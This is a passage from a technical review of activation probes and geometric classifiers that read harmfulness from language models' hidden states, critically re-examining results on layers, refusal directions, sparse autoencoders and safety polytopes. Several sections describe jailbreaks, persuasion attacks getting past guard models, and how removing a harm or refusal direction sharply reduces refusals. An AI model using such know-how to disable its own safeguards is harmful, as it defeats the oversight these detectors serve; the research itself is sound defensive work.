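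The best layer has a weight of 1 and the worst has a weight of 0, so the worst is excluded. If F1 ranged from 70 to 79, a layer with an F1 of 76 would have a weight of 0.67. Finally, SIREN multiplies the selected values from each layer by that layer's weight and feeds them all into a small neural network with two or three hidden layers, which produces the verdict. Training SIREN's 14 million parameters for Qwen3-4B takes about six hours on one A100 GPU.

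A small fraction of a model's neurons is enough to classify safety almost as well as all of them. On Llama 3.2 1B, a threshold of 0.6 kept 571 of 32,706 neurons and gave an average F1 of 84.0. A threshold of 0.9 kept 4,214 and gave 85.8, while keeping all of them gave 85.7. The discarded neurons may still contain information about safety, because an L1 penalty tends to keep only one of several neurons that carry the same information. The selection also depends on how the values are scaled, since a neuron with small values needs a larger weight to have the same effect.

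Weighting the layers instead of treating them equally raised average F1 by 1.3 points on each of the two models tested. Nearly half of the gain came from the OpenAI Moderation set. SIREN's training data included 1,344 of that set's 1,680 texts, which leaves at most 336 for testing, so the gain there corresponds to roughly a dozen texts.

The full classifier reached an average F1 of 86.7 on Qwen3-4B, against about 79 for the best single-layer probe. Jiao and colleagues attribute this gain of about 8 points to combining layers. But the final network is also nonlinear, while the single-layer probes are linear, and this difference could explain part of the gain. A fairer comparison would train the same kind of network on the best single layer.

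Because SIREN averages over tokens, it can classify text that is still being written. It can keep a running average over the tokens so far and classify it after each new token, without extra training. It can also score a single token, which gives a rough idea of which words contributed to the classification.

### Prototypes from several layers

Chrabąszcz and colleagues combine layers in a simpler way. Their method, MLPM, stores two prototypes for each layer, which are the average last-token vectors of the safe and unsafe training texts. A new text is compared with both, using the Mahalanobis distance:

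d(z, μ) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Mahalanobis distance measures distance relative to how much the texts normally vary in each direction. In the example, the short unsafe text at (4, 2) has an ordinary squared distance of 16 from the unsafe average and 13 from the safe one, so the nearest prototype gives the wrong label. Its squared Mahalanobis distances are 2 and 18.5, which give the correct label. Half the difference between them is 8.25, the LDA score in the table. When both classes share a covariance matrix, classifying by squared Mahalanobis distance is equivalent to using a linear probe whose weights come directly from averages and covariances.

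MLPM then learns how much to rely on each layer's result, with an L1 penalty that removes most layers. It performed well with as few as 1,000 training examples. The researchers also tested each part of the method separately. These are average F1 scores on eight datasets:

| Distance | Layers | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo2 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Last | 77.2 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 75.0 |
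| Ordinary | Several | 83.7 | 80.4 | 85.7 | 79.0 |
| Mahalanobis | Last | 86.3 | 84.2 | 89.4 | 85.4 |
| Mahalanobis | Several | 88.3 | 87.6 | 90.2 | 86.0 |

The better distance measure adds 6 to 10 points with the last layer alone. Using several layers then adds another 0.6 to 3.4 points. The table has no row for the best single layer, so some of that second gain could come from no longer depending on the last layer, rather than from combining layers.

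Mohammad and Bayazıt made that comparison and found that using all layers beat the best single layer by 0.8 to 1.3 points. They also report a gain of 1.8 points on OLMo2, but that figure comes from comparing an average over eight datasets with an average over seven. On the seven datasets that both classifiers share, the gain is 1.0 points. Combining layers therefore seems to help, but probably by much less than SIREN's 8 points.

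### Polynomial probes

A linear probe adds up separate pieces of evidence, so it can't represent a case where the meaning of one piece depends on another. For example, z₁ might be +1 for helping and −1 for hindering, and z₂ might be +1 for a crime and −1 for something worthwhile. Helping a fraud (+1, +1) and sabotaging a charity (−1, −1) are unsafe. Stopping a fraud (−1, +1) and helping a charity (+1, −1) are safe. No linear probe on z₁ and z₂ can classify more than three of the four correctly, but the product z₁z₂ is positive only for the two unsafe cases.

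*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) adds products like this to a linear probe. With terms up to degree N, the score is

s = w₀ + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ, for k = 2 to N and r = 1 to R

Each uₖᵣ is a learned direction. Raising the product of uₖᵣ and z to the power k creates combinations of k neurons without a separate weight for each one. On Gemma 3 27B, a linear probe has 5,377 parameters, and the version with N = 5 and R = 64 has about 1.4 million.

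Oldfield and colleagues train their polynomial classifier one degree at a time and freeze the earlier terms, so it still works if it stops early. It can score every text with the linear part and calculate the higher terms only when the probability is close to 50%. This gave results similar to those of the full polynomial, with little more computation than a linear probe.

The extra terms improved F1 on WildGuard's test set by between 0.04 and 1.35 points on four models, although accuracy on a few harm categories, such as private information, rose by almost 10 points. Results for Llama 3.2 3B at different layers suggest that some of the overall gain makes up for a poor choice of layer:

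| Layer, out of 28 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 84.5 | 84.5 | 84.6 | 83.2 | 82.8 |
| Polynomial probe | 84.4 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 84.5 | 83.8 |

The paper's main results for this model come from layer 16, where the polynomial leads by 1.3 points, compared with only 0.2 at layer 12. Moving the linear probe from layer 16 to layer 12 improves it about as much as adding more than half a million parameters at layer 16.

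The polynomial also shows exactly how much each pair of neurons contributed to a score, but this breakdown is of limited use. A request for instructions to make a nuclear bomb scored 18.11 in total, and the most influential pairs contributed only 0.005 each. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that these contributions are hard for people to interpret.

### Which layers carry the signal

In *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models* (2024), Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each layer of several small models and found that middle layers usually beat the last one. They put the best layers at about 50% to 75% of the way through the model, although their table includes some earlier ones, such as layer 12 of 32 in Llama Guard 3 8B. The differences were small. In Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 was 0.96 at layer 12 and 0.94 at the last layer, and in Qwen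 2.5 0.5B, layers 5, 12 and 24 all reached 0.95.

Later researchers agree that a good layer exists but disagree about where it is. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) look for the layer where safe and unsafe texts are furthest apart and train a linear classifier there. They report that this works for encoders and chatbot-style models, and in 16 languages besides English. Oldfield and colleagues describe the best layers in the Llama 3.2 family as "middle-late", but the scores for the 3B model peak at layer 12 of 28, slightly before the middle.

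Mohammad and Bayazıt argue that no single layer is enough. They fit an LDA direction at each layer and measure how closely the last token's hidden state points along it, which gives one number per layer. The numbers tend to rise steadily through the model for harmful prompts, while they stay near zero for harmless ones. Their classifier, HERALD, uses seven features of this curve, including its final value, how consistently it rises, and the layer where it first passes a threshold.

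The table compares the studies that give results for particular models.

| Study | Model | Vector used | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldfield and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Average over tokens | 12 of 28 |
| Oldfield and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Average over tokens | 10 to 12 of 32 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Average over tokens | Middle |
| Chrabąszcz and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Last token | Middle |
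| Chrabąszcz and colleagues | OLMo2 7B | Last token | Final |
| Mohammad and Bayazıt | Llama 3.1 8B | Last token | Late third, narrowly |
| Mohammad and Bayazıt | Mistral 7B | Last token | Middle third |
| Mohammad and Bayazıt | OLMo2 7B | Last token | Late third |

**Pooling**, the step that reduces a text to one vector, may account for part of the pattern. Probes that average over tokens do best in the middle layers or earlier, while those that use the last token sometimes do best near the final layer. A possible reason is that in late layers, each token's state increasingly reflects the prediction of the next token, so an average over the whole prompt mixes many unrelated predictions. At the last token, the next thing to predict is the start of the reply, so the state there may indicate a coming refusal. The two results for Llama 3.1 8B fit this explanation, but Oldfield and colleagues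 apparently used the version without chat training, so pooling may not be the only cause.

The signal's location also depends on the model. Both last-token studies found it in the middle of Mistral and near the end of OLMo2, even though one used the outputs of feed-forward networks and the other used hidden states. But *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried every layer of an OLMo chat model and chose intermediate layer 15. Size can also matter within a model family. In the DangerLens experiment, the hidden difference between the matched models was largest near the middle of the 4-billion-parameter version, but closer to the output in the smaller and larger versions. That measure counts harmful concepts, so the result isn't directly comparable with a probe's accuracy.

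**Instruction tuning**, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, affects how well a probe generalises. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that models without it worked well on texts like those in the training set, but lost more performance than instruction-tuned ones on unfamiliar datasets. Oldfield and colleagues' probes reached an F1 of about 84 to 86 on two models without chat training. The information that separates harmful from harmless texts therefore seems to be present before safety training, though safety training may make it easier to use on new kinds of text. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* argues that safety training creates the separation and that removing this training makes the separation collapse, which seems too strong as a general claim.

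How many of a model's layers the task requires depends on the dataset, because early layers do well when surface features are enough to distinguish the classes. Sawtell and colleagues took their safe texts from real conversations and their unsafe texts from a collection of harmful requests, so a classifier could do well by recognising the source. On a different task, detecting attempts to override a chatbot's instructions, the first layer of Qwen 2.5 0.5B was enough for an F1 of 0.96.

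The depth at which the signal appears also varies by harm category. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mohammad and Bayazıt's curve passed the threshold at around layer 7 for jailbreaks, 14 for direct harmful requests and 19 for social stereotypes. They explain that jailbreaks hide their intent and reveal it gradually, but in that case the signal should appear later for jailbreaks than for direct requests. They also seem to confuse depth in the model with position in the text, since even early layers at the last token can draw on the whole prompt. Perhaps the early layers are picking up the style of a jailbreak.

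The scores also call for caution, because even very weak classifiers score fairly high. On Llama 3.1 8B, HERALD had an average F1 of 77.2 with random directions and 80.6 with the first token, whose state can't reflect any later word. The early third of the layers scored 80.4, so it added little over these weak classifiers. The middle and late thirds were clearly better, at 84.2 and 84.9, but the difference between those two is too small to support a strong conclusion.

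The layers where harm is easiest to read may not be those that influence the model's behaviour. Mohammad and Bayazıt removed the harm direction from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B while it answered 200 jailbreak prompts. Removing it at the layer where classification scores rose fastest, typically between layers 14 and 18, reduced refusals from 94.5% to 61.0%. Removing it at layer 30 reduced them only to 88.0%, even though the late layers had given slightly better classification scores.

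Anyone building a probe should test several layers, using the model, pooling method and kind of text they plan to use in practice. If the users write in several languages, the test should cover them, because a layer chosen on English alone might work less well in other languages. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found that the safety signal in its Llama and Qwen models was strongest in late layers, where it was also most closely tied to the language of the text. Gemma did not follow this pattern.

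Developers can ignore small differences in accuracy between layers. On WildGuard's 1,725 test prompts, an accuracy of 86% has a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way, which is more than the gap between most neighbouring layers. If two layers score about the same, the earlier one takes less compute to run as a standalone classifier, because the developer can delete the layers after it. For example, stopping at layer 12 of Llama Guard 3 8B leaves 3.1 billion of the 7.5 billion parameters that Sawtell and colleagues count in the full stack.

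## The shape of the boundary between safe and unsafe

A linear probe scores texts along a single direction, as if "unsafe" were one property that a text has more or less of. A model could instead represent fraud, self-harm and hate speech separately, with nothing in common except that people call them all unsafe. The geometry of hidden states offers some evidence about which is true, but several of the most striking results depend heavily on the measurement method.

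### A single direction

The simplest direction is the difference between the average hidden states for unsafe and safe text. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) fitted such directions, and a refined version, on 12 small models with only 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The refined directions had an average AUROC of 0.982 and caught 80% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%.

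More than one direction may separate harmful from harmless prompts well. Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of reducing a prompt to a vector at the same layer: taking the highest value of each number across the prompt's tokens, and taking the last token after the chat formatting. The resulting directions were about 73° apart, where 90° would mean they had nothing in common. Yet each separated harmful from harmless prompts well when applied to the other method's vectors, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99. Harmful and harmless prompts evidently differ in many ways, and a probe uses whichever differences are clearest in its inputs.

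The direction also changes with depth. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) compares self-harm directions within four models by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine was 0.76 to 0.92 between neighbouring layers, but only 0.14 to 0.38 between the first and last thirds of a model.

Researchers can test whether one direction holds all the signal by removing that direction from every hidden state and fitting a new one. The results seem to conflict. When Llorente-Saguer did this on four chat models, the average AUROC fell to 0.60. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained probes for 55 kinds of harm on Llama 3.1 8B, removed each probe's direction, and found that a second set of probes was still accurate.

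Simple arithmetic probably explains much of this. Llorente-Saguer removed the difference between the two classes' averages, which makes the averages equal and leaves a linear score little basis for separating the classes. Shah and colleagues removed the weights of a trained probe, which usually point in a different direction. In the earlier two-number example with eight texts, removing the difference of averages, (3, 2), leaves the safe and unsafe texts with the same four values, so the AUROC is 0.5. Removing the better classifier's direction, (6, 0.25), leaves an AUROC of 0.69. A collapse after removing the difference of averages is therefore weak evidence that the model represents harmfulness in one place.

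### Harmfulness and refusal

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a direction fitted on the two groups might measure whether the model will refuse rather than whether the request is harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by including harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

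They read the hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at a slightly later token, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn. Harmful requests that the model went on to accept tended to lie near other harmful requests at the first token, but near other accepted requests at the second. The token position therefore determines whether a probe mostly reads harmfulness or the model's decision to accept or refuse.

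Zhao and colleagues then added each direction to the model's hidden states as it ran, a technique called steering. Both directions made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the directions apart, they added a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

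The second result could also have occurred because "No" is a natural way to begin a refusal. In a discussion under their summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers agree that the refusal direction may work by directly producing refusal words. If so, an unchanged "No" doesn't show that the model still judged the request harmless. The switch to "Certainly" is better evidence, since a push towards refusal is unlikely to produce it. Asking whether the request is harmless, so that "No" means harmful, would help show which explanation is right.

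Other experiments support the separation between harmfulness and refusal. Llorente-Saguer tested models after other developers had removed the refusal direction from their weights. Harmful prompts were as easy to detect as before, with AUROC within 0.003 of its earlier value. In *harmfulness directions in olmo*, adding a harmfulness direction at high strengths made the model refuse almost everything, but subtracting it reduced refusals only modestly from a baseline of 31%. Harmfulness seems to be one of several causes of refusal.

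The distinction matters most when a jailbreak succeeds. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier from the harmfulness clusters and tested it on harmful requests that had got past Qwen2 through persuasion. It caught 75% of them, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. A later method, *HARC* (2026), fine-tunes models to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions, so that they refuse more reliably when they recognise harm.

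### Different kinds of harm

Shah and colleagues found that their 55 probes pointed in almost the same direction. They measured this by effective rank, the smallest number of perpendicular directions needed to account for a chosen share of the probes' combined weights. At 95%, the effective rank was 1 in all but one layer. If the 55 directions were equally long and equally similar to one another, any two would be about 18° apart.

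The evidence for a single notion of harm is weaker than it looks, because each probe had just 10 harmful prompts and the safe examples came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Any difference between the harmful questions and Alpaca's instructions, including style, will appear in all 55 directions. The highest-scoring words raise the same doubt. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their top ten, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the", which suggest news reports more than weapons or theft. The probes were right 90% of the time on held-out data from the same sources, but averaged 65% when combined into one classifier and tested on HarmBench and school maths problems.

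Directions measured from the same safe baseline also resemble one another for purely geometric reasons. Suppose the averages for cooking, football, tax and Alpaca are all equally far from one another. The directions from Alpaca to the other three are then 60° apart, with a cosine of 0.5, even though the topics are unrelated. Only a cosine well above 0.5 would suggest that the topics share a property, which could still be style.

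The categories stay distinct with more data. *harmfulness directions in olmo* used 1,000 prompts for each of seven BeaverTails categories and followed the categories' directions through 39 checkpoints (saved versions of the model) of Olmo 3 7B, from before training to the finished chat model. The directions for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drugs stayed fairly close together. Privacy was the clearest outlier, and hate speech and discrimination were in between. Much of this pattern was already present before training, when the weights were random, so it must have come from the wording of the prompts. The largest rearrangement happened during the first 100,000 training steps and is better evidence of something the model learned.

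A single direction captures some harms much better than others. Mohammad and Bayazıt measured how consistently their harm score rises from layer to layer in Llama 3.1 8B. Their consistency index was 0.83 for jailbreaks but only 0.58 for social stereotypes, compared with 0.49 for harmless prompts. They suggest that a single direction is not enough for harms that depend on culture. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary between kinds of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent.

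The boundary most plausibly has a component shared across harms, plus separate components for particular harms. The size of the shared component is still hard to estimate because most of these studies take their safe texts from Alpaca.

### Sparse autoencoders and language

A sparse autoencoder offers a way to look for several components without deciding in advance what they are. It is a small network that rewrites a hidden state x as a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then tries to reconstruct x:

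f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features:

|x̂ − x|² + λ Σ |fⱼ|

Each column of W₂ is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. Training uses no safety labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to. They hope each feature will correspond to one concept, such as weapons or the Hindi language.

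*When Safety Speaks a Language* (August 2026) uses these features to examine whether safety is independent of language. For each layer and language, it compares the directions of the five features that best predicted a harmful reply with those of the five that best identified the language. In the late layers, the average cosine similarity was 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, where it reached 0.57 for Hindi. In Gemma, the late-layer values were between 0.08 and 0.13. The harmful-reply features predict what the model will do, so they may reflect refusal as much as harmfulness.

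Because of this overlap, changing the features could also change the language of a model's replies. Switching off the harm features for Hindi prompts reduced harmful replies in all three models, but Llama and Qwen also began to answer in other languages, while Gemma mostly stayed in Hindi. In another experiment, the researchers suppressed the harmless features for Vietnamese prompts and replaced the harm features with those found for Chinese. The share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points in Qwen, 5 in Gemma and less than 1 in Llama. The Vietnamese and Chinese features were also most alike in Qwen, followed by Gemma and then Llama, but with three models the two orders would match by chance one time in six.

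A model can have a shared notion of harm across languages even if its representation of harm overlaps with its representation of language. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) combines harmfulness directions from widely used languages into a ten-dimensional space. With a few labelled examples from a less common language, a classifier in that space did better than one based on a single direction. A direction for Hindi could contain both a general harm component and a component specific to Hindi.

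Sparse autoencoders have been disappointing as classifiers. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to try to detect harmful intent in prompts with unfamiliar jailbreaks. No single feature was enough to fit even the training data. A classifier using about 20 features fit the training data but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks than an ordinary linear probe, which was nearly perfect. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the hidden states also did worse, so the autoencoder had lost relevant information. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* likewise reports no consistent advantage over simple methods on a range of probing tasks.

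Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent harmful intent as a basic concept, and that the linear probe may combine many other concepts. Alternatively, the concept may exist and the autoencoder may have failed to find it.

### The safety polytope

If there are several kinds of harm, a classifier could give each its own boundary. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, describe the safe region as a polytope, a shape with flat sides. A text with features f is safe only if it satisfies every one of K constraints:

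φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ, for k = 1 to K

Each φₖ is a direction and each ξₖ is a threshold. A text counts as unsafe if it breaks any one constraint. The features come from a "concept encoder", which has the same form as the encoder in a sparse autoencoder but is trained on the safety labels.

In the earlier example of helping and hindering, which no linear probe could classify, suppose the encoder computes f₁ = ReLU(z₁ + z₂) and f₂ = ReLU(−z₁ − z₂), and the constraints are f₁ ≤ 1 and f₂ ≤ 1.

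| Request | z | f | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help a fraud | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | Breaks the first constraint |
| Sabotage a charity | (−1, −1) | (0, 2) | Breaks the second constraint |
| Stop a fraud | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | Safe |
| Help a charity | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | Safe |

During training, a safe text incurs a penalty for every constraint that it breaks or comes within a margin κ of breaking:

Σₖ max(0, κ + φₖ · f − ξₖ)

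Training assigns each unsafe text to one constraint and applies a penalty unless the text breaks that constraint by at least κ. Different constraints can therefore cover different unsafe texts, even though the training data labels texts only as "safe" or "unsafe".

Chen and colleagues found that the constraints specialised. They hid words in BeaverTails texts about child abuse and measured how much each constraint's output changed. One constraint responded mainly to kidnapping, another to sexual content, and a third to bullying. They also measured how strongly each constraint was statistically associated with the 14 BeaverTails categories. Without the concept encoder, one constraint was the best match for six categories, but no constraint was the best match for more than two when the encoder was used.

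The published associations are relative, however, because Chen and colleagues divided the scores in each category by the highest one. Every category therefore has a constraint that scores 1, even if the underlying association is weak. Many of the other constraints rarely had any effect.

Extra constraints improved classification only moderately. For Ministral 8B, average accuracy over the BeaverTails categories rose from 76.8% with one constraint to 82.5% with 40. On the attack data from the main experiments, a standard neural network of similar size was more accurate than the polytope on all three models, by 2 to 6 percentage points. The polytope's main attraction is that people can inspect its constraints one at a time and developers can use them to steer a model.

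### Two constraints per category

In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) trained a separate polytope for each BeaverTails harm category to find how many constraints a single category needs. With random starting directions on Qwen2 1.5B, the best number of constraints ranged from 5 to 25.

They then replaced the concept encoder with a sparse autoencoder of 16,384 features, which they first trained without safety labels. Next, they clustered the unsafe texts in each category by their features and used the centre of each cluster as the starting direction for one constraint. Finally, they trained the autoencoder and the constraints together using the safety labels.

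With this method, two constraints were chosen for 12 of the 13 categories with results on Qwen3.5 9B, giving accuracies of about 95% to 99%. Non-violent unethical behaviour needed three, and results for the fourteenth category, sexual content, are missing. On the smaller Qwen2 model, two constraints were chosen for 10 of the 14 categories. Uehara and colleagues treat these results as suggestive evidence that safety boundaries have a simple linear description.

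The number two may come from the selection method. The researchers chose the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which compares a text's average distance to its own cluster, a, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, b:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score needs at least two clusters, so the method could never choose one. It might well choose two even for a category whose unsafe texts formed a single cluster. The score also measures how neatly the unsafe texts divide among themselves, rather than how well the constraints separate them from safe texts. For child abuse on Qwen2, two constraints reached 83.3% accuracy, while five with random starting directions reached 93.1%.

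It is also unclear how much the autoencoder contributed on the larger model. A separate sweep over layers used two constraints with random starting directions, and averaged 97.2% at layer 32. The autoencoder versions averaged 97.0% over the 13 categories with results. These are the sweep's accuracies for the chat version of Qwen3.5 9B and for the base version, which lacks chat training:

| Layer | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 30 | 32 |
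|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 91.0 | 95.2 | 93.1 | 92.1 | 94.9 | 91.0 | 96.4 | 98.5 | 97.2 |
| Base | 95.6 | 94.9 | 92.8 | 93.8 | 95.6 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 93.4 | 94.2 |

Uehara and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning moves safety information towards later layers. Accuracy rose clearly with depth in Qwen2 1.5B, from 81.2% at layer 4 to 89.0% at layer 28. The trend was not quite significant in the chat version of Qwen3.5 (p = 0.053) and was absent in the base version. They also attribute differences between models to capability, but gpt-oss-20b reached only 88.1%, well below the smaller Qwen3.5.

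### Cones and cylinders

A flat constraint flags everything on one side of it, however far the text lies from the direction that defines the harm. Uehara and colleagues tried a cone, which flags only texts within a certain angle of that direction. If φ is the cone's axis, with length 1, a is its tip, and α is the angle between its axis and its side, then

score = (z − a) · φ − |z − a| cos α

A positive score means the text is inside the cone and therefore unsafe. Suppose the axis and the tip a are both (1, 0), and α is 45°. For the point z = (3, 1), z − a is (2, 1), so the score is 2 − √5 × 0.707, or about 0.42. For (2, 3), z − a is (1, 3), so the score is 1 − √10 × 0.707, or about −1.24.

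| Point | Angle from the axis | Cone | Flat constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 27° | 0.42, unsafe | 2, unsafe |
| (2, 3) | 72° | −1.24, safe | 1, unsafe |

At 90°, the cosine is zero and the cone becomes a flat constraint. This happened on its own when the axis and angle were trained in a simpler two-step schedule, and accuracy fell as low as 53.5%, for drugs on the base model. Training the axis first, then the angle, and then both together solved the problem and kept accuracy at about 93% or above in every category.

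The best cone settings still produced an average angle of 87.1°. At that angle, the cone in the example would also flag (2, 3), with a score of 0.84. Some categories, such as child abuse and self-harm, had much narrower cones of about 50°.

Starting from the autoencoder's clusters instead of ordinary ones improved the cone in 12 of 13 categories but made no significant difference to the polytope (p = 0.11). With ordinary clusters, the cone was less accurate than the polytope in 10 of 13 categories. When both started from the autoencoder's clusters on the chat model, each was more accurate in five categories and they tied in two. The autoencoder therefore seems mainly to have brought the cone up to the polytope's level. This direct comparison doesn't support the inference Uehara and colleagues draw from the cone's improvement, that it captures the shape of the unsafe clusters better.

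The researchers also expected cones to do best where the unsafe texts were concentrated in a narrow range of directions. The correlation was 0.57 on the base model, with a confidence interval that just included zero, and a non-significant 0.24 on the chat model.

The cone did outperform the polytope when Uehara and colleagues trained one classifier with 36 constraints on all 14 categories together, with 95.6% accuracy compared with 94.0%. They attribute the polytope's poor result to the lengths of its directions, which varied from 4.9 to 17.3 and so gave its constraints unequal weight. The cone's directions all have length 1.

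A third shape, the cylinder, supports that explanation. Its safe region lies outside a given radius around the axis and between two flat ends. On Qwen2, it did not beat the best polytope in any category, and for violence it reached only 60.6%, compared with the polytope's 88.4%. In the combined experiment, 27 of its 36 radii shrank to zero, leaving little more than pairs of flat ends, but it reached 95.0%, one point above the polytope. Its directions also had length 1, so most of the polytope's disadvantage probably came from scaling rather than flatness.

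### Labels, features and the model

All these accuracies come from training and testing on English BeaverTails data. The combined experiment used almost 298,000 samples, about three times the number of distinct exchanges in BeaverTails, so some test texts may also have been in the training data.

The choice of safe texts matters too. If the safe examples for the drugs category come from BeaverTails' general pool, most of them will have nothing to do with drugs, and the classifier can score well by recognising the topic. The sweep over layers is consistent with this, since accuracy with the base model was already 95.6% at layer 4, which is early for a judgment about what the user intends.

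Uehara and colleagues ran one test closer to real use, on 482 prompts with the smaller Qwen2 model. They used NemoGuard, a guard model from Nvidia, as a comparison.

| Method | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 82.4% | 96.5% |
| With polytope | 84.1% | 89.3% |
| With NemoGuard on replies | 83.0% | 95.5% |
| With NemoGuard on prompts | 82.4% | 89.4% |

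The polytope blocked an extra 1.7% of harmful prompts, which is at most eight prompts, and an extra 7.2% of helpful ones. If 1% of an operator's traffic were harmful, it would block about 420 more helpful prompts for each additional harmful one. The check took 0.18 milliseconds, compared with about 59 for NemoGuard, but speed hardly makes up for this many false alarms. The researchers didn't test the larger model or the cone on these prompts.

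A simple boundary in the feature space may also be a product of training. An ordinary neural classifier can end in a linear layer even when the original problem is complicated, because its earlier layers learn to rearrange the data until a flat boundary works. The concept encoder does this in the helping and hindering example, where two flat constraints solve a problem that was not linear in the original hidden states. Uehara and colleagues' autoencoder continues to learn while the constraints are trained, so its features can adapt to the labels in the same way. Two flat constraints in that space show that BeaverTails' labels are easy to predict from the model's hidden states, but not that the model itself divides texts into safe and unsafe with two flat boundaries.

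Using a boundary to change the model's behaviour gives better evidence that the boundary reflects something in the model. When Chen and colleagues moved hidden states back inside their polytope while Llama 2 7B was generating text, the success rate of attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.3%, and the model's score on a general knowledge test barely dropped. A neural network that classified the same texts more accurately was less effective for steering. However, the polytope's training data included some of the attack types used in the test, and steering Ministral sometimes produced incoherent text, which can also stop an attack.

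A researcher could separate the effect of the labels from that of the model more directly by labelling the same texts under two different policies and fitting a polytope to each set of labels. If the two boundaries were equally neat but in different places, the neatness would come from the fitting method and the labels. If one policy's polytope consistently needed fewer constraints, even with a fixed encoder that was not trained on either set of labels, the model's representation would be a more likely explanation.

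## Checking what a probe has learned

An accurate probe shows that a model's hidden states contain information that correlates with the labels. That information may not represent harm, and even if it does, the model may not use it.

### Readable information and used information

A hidden state contains a lot of information that the model doesn't need to predict the next word. A researcher could easily train a probe to detect whether a prompt begins with "How", but few people would conclude that the model uses this information in determining whether to refuse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that hidden states can retain information from earlier processing that later layers never access. *What do your logits know?* (2026) likewise treats a probe's accuracy as a measure of what information is available, not of what the model uses.

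*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review, describes a common view that linear probes reveal features the model uses, while more complex probes may infer features it doesn't. This view has some basis, because each layer works largely by taking weighted sums of the hidden state, so a property that a linear probe can read is also easy for the next layer to use. But the next layer may still not use it.

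A probe that detects information about harm can be useful as a filter whether or not the model uses that information. A researcher who claims that the model itself recognises harm needs further evidence. For both purposes, the probe must detect harm rather than a cue that happened to accompany it in the training data.

A probe can easily pick up the cue, as a small example shows. Suppose z₁ is +1 for a harmful text and −1 for a harmless one, and z₂ is +3 for a question and −3 for an instruction. If every harmful training text is a question and every harmless one is an instruction, the class averages are (1, 3) and (−1, −3). The difference between them points along (1, 3), so the score is s = z₁ + 3z₂.

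| Text | Hidden state | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question | (1, 3) | 10 | Unsafe |
| Harmless instruction | (−1, −3) | −10 | Safe |
| Harmful instruction | (1, −3) | −8 | Safe (wrong) |
| Harmless question | (−1, 3) | 8 | Unsafe (wrong) |

The probe correctly classifies every training text and every held-out text from the same sources. But it fails on any text that has the cue without the harm or the harm without the cue, even though z₁ alone would classify all four correctly. Both z₁ and z₂ separated the training texts equally well, and the fitting method favored z₂ because its values were larger.

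### Probes that learned phrasing

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of failure in seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained each probe on last-token activations from the last layer, using up to about 500 prompts from each of two datasets, one harmful and one harmless. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

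The researchers then kept Alpaca, the set of ordinary instructions, as the harmless training data and tested the probes on three datasets not used in training. Two of these, HarmBench and AdvBench, contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them is the same as recall. The third, Dolly, contains only harmless requests.

| Model | Harmful training set | Accuracy, same datasets | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged | Dolly flagged |
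|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 5.4% |

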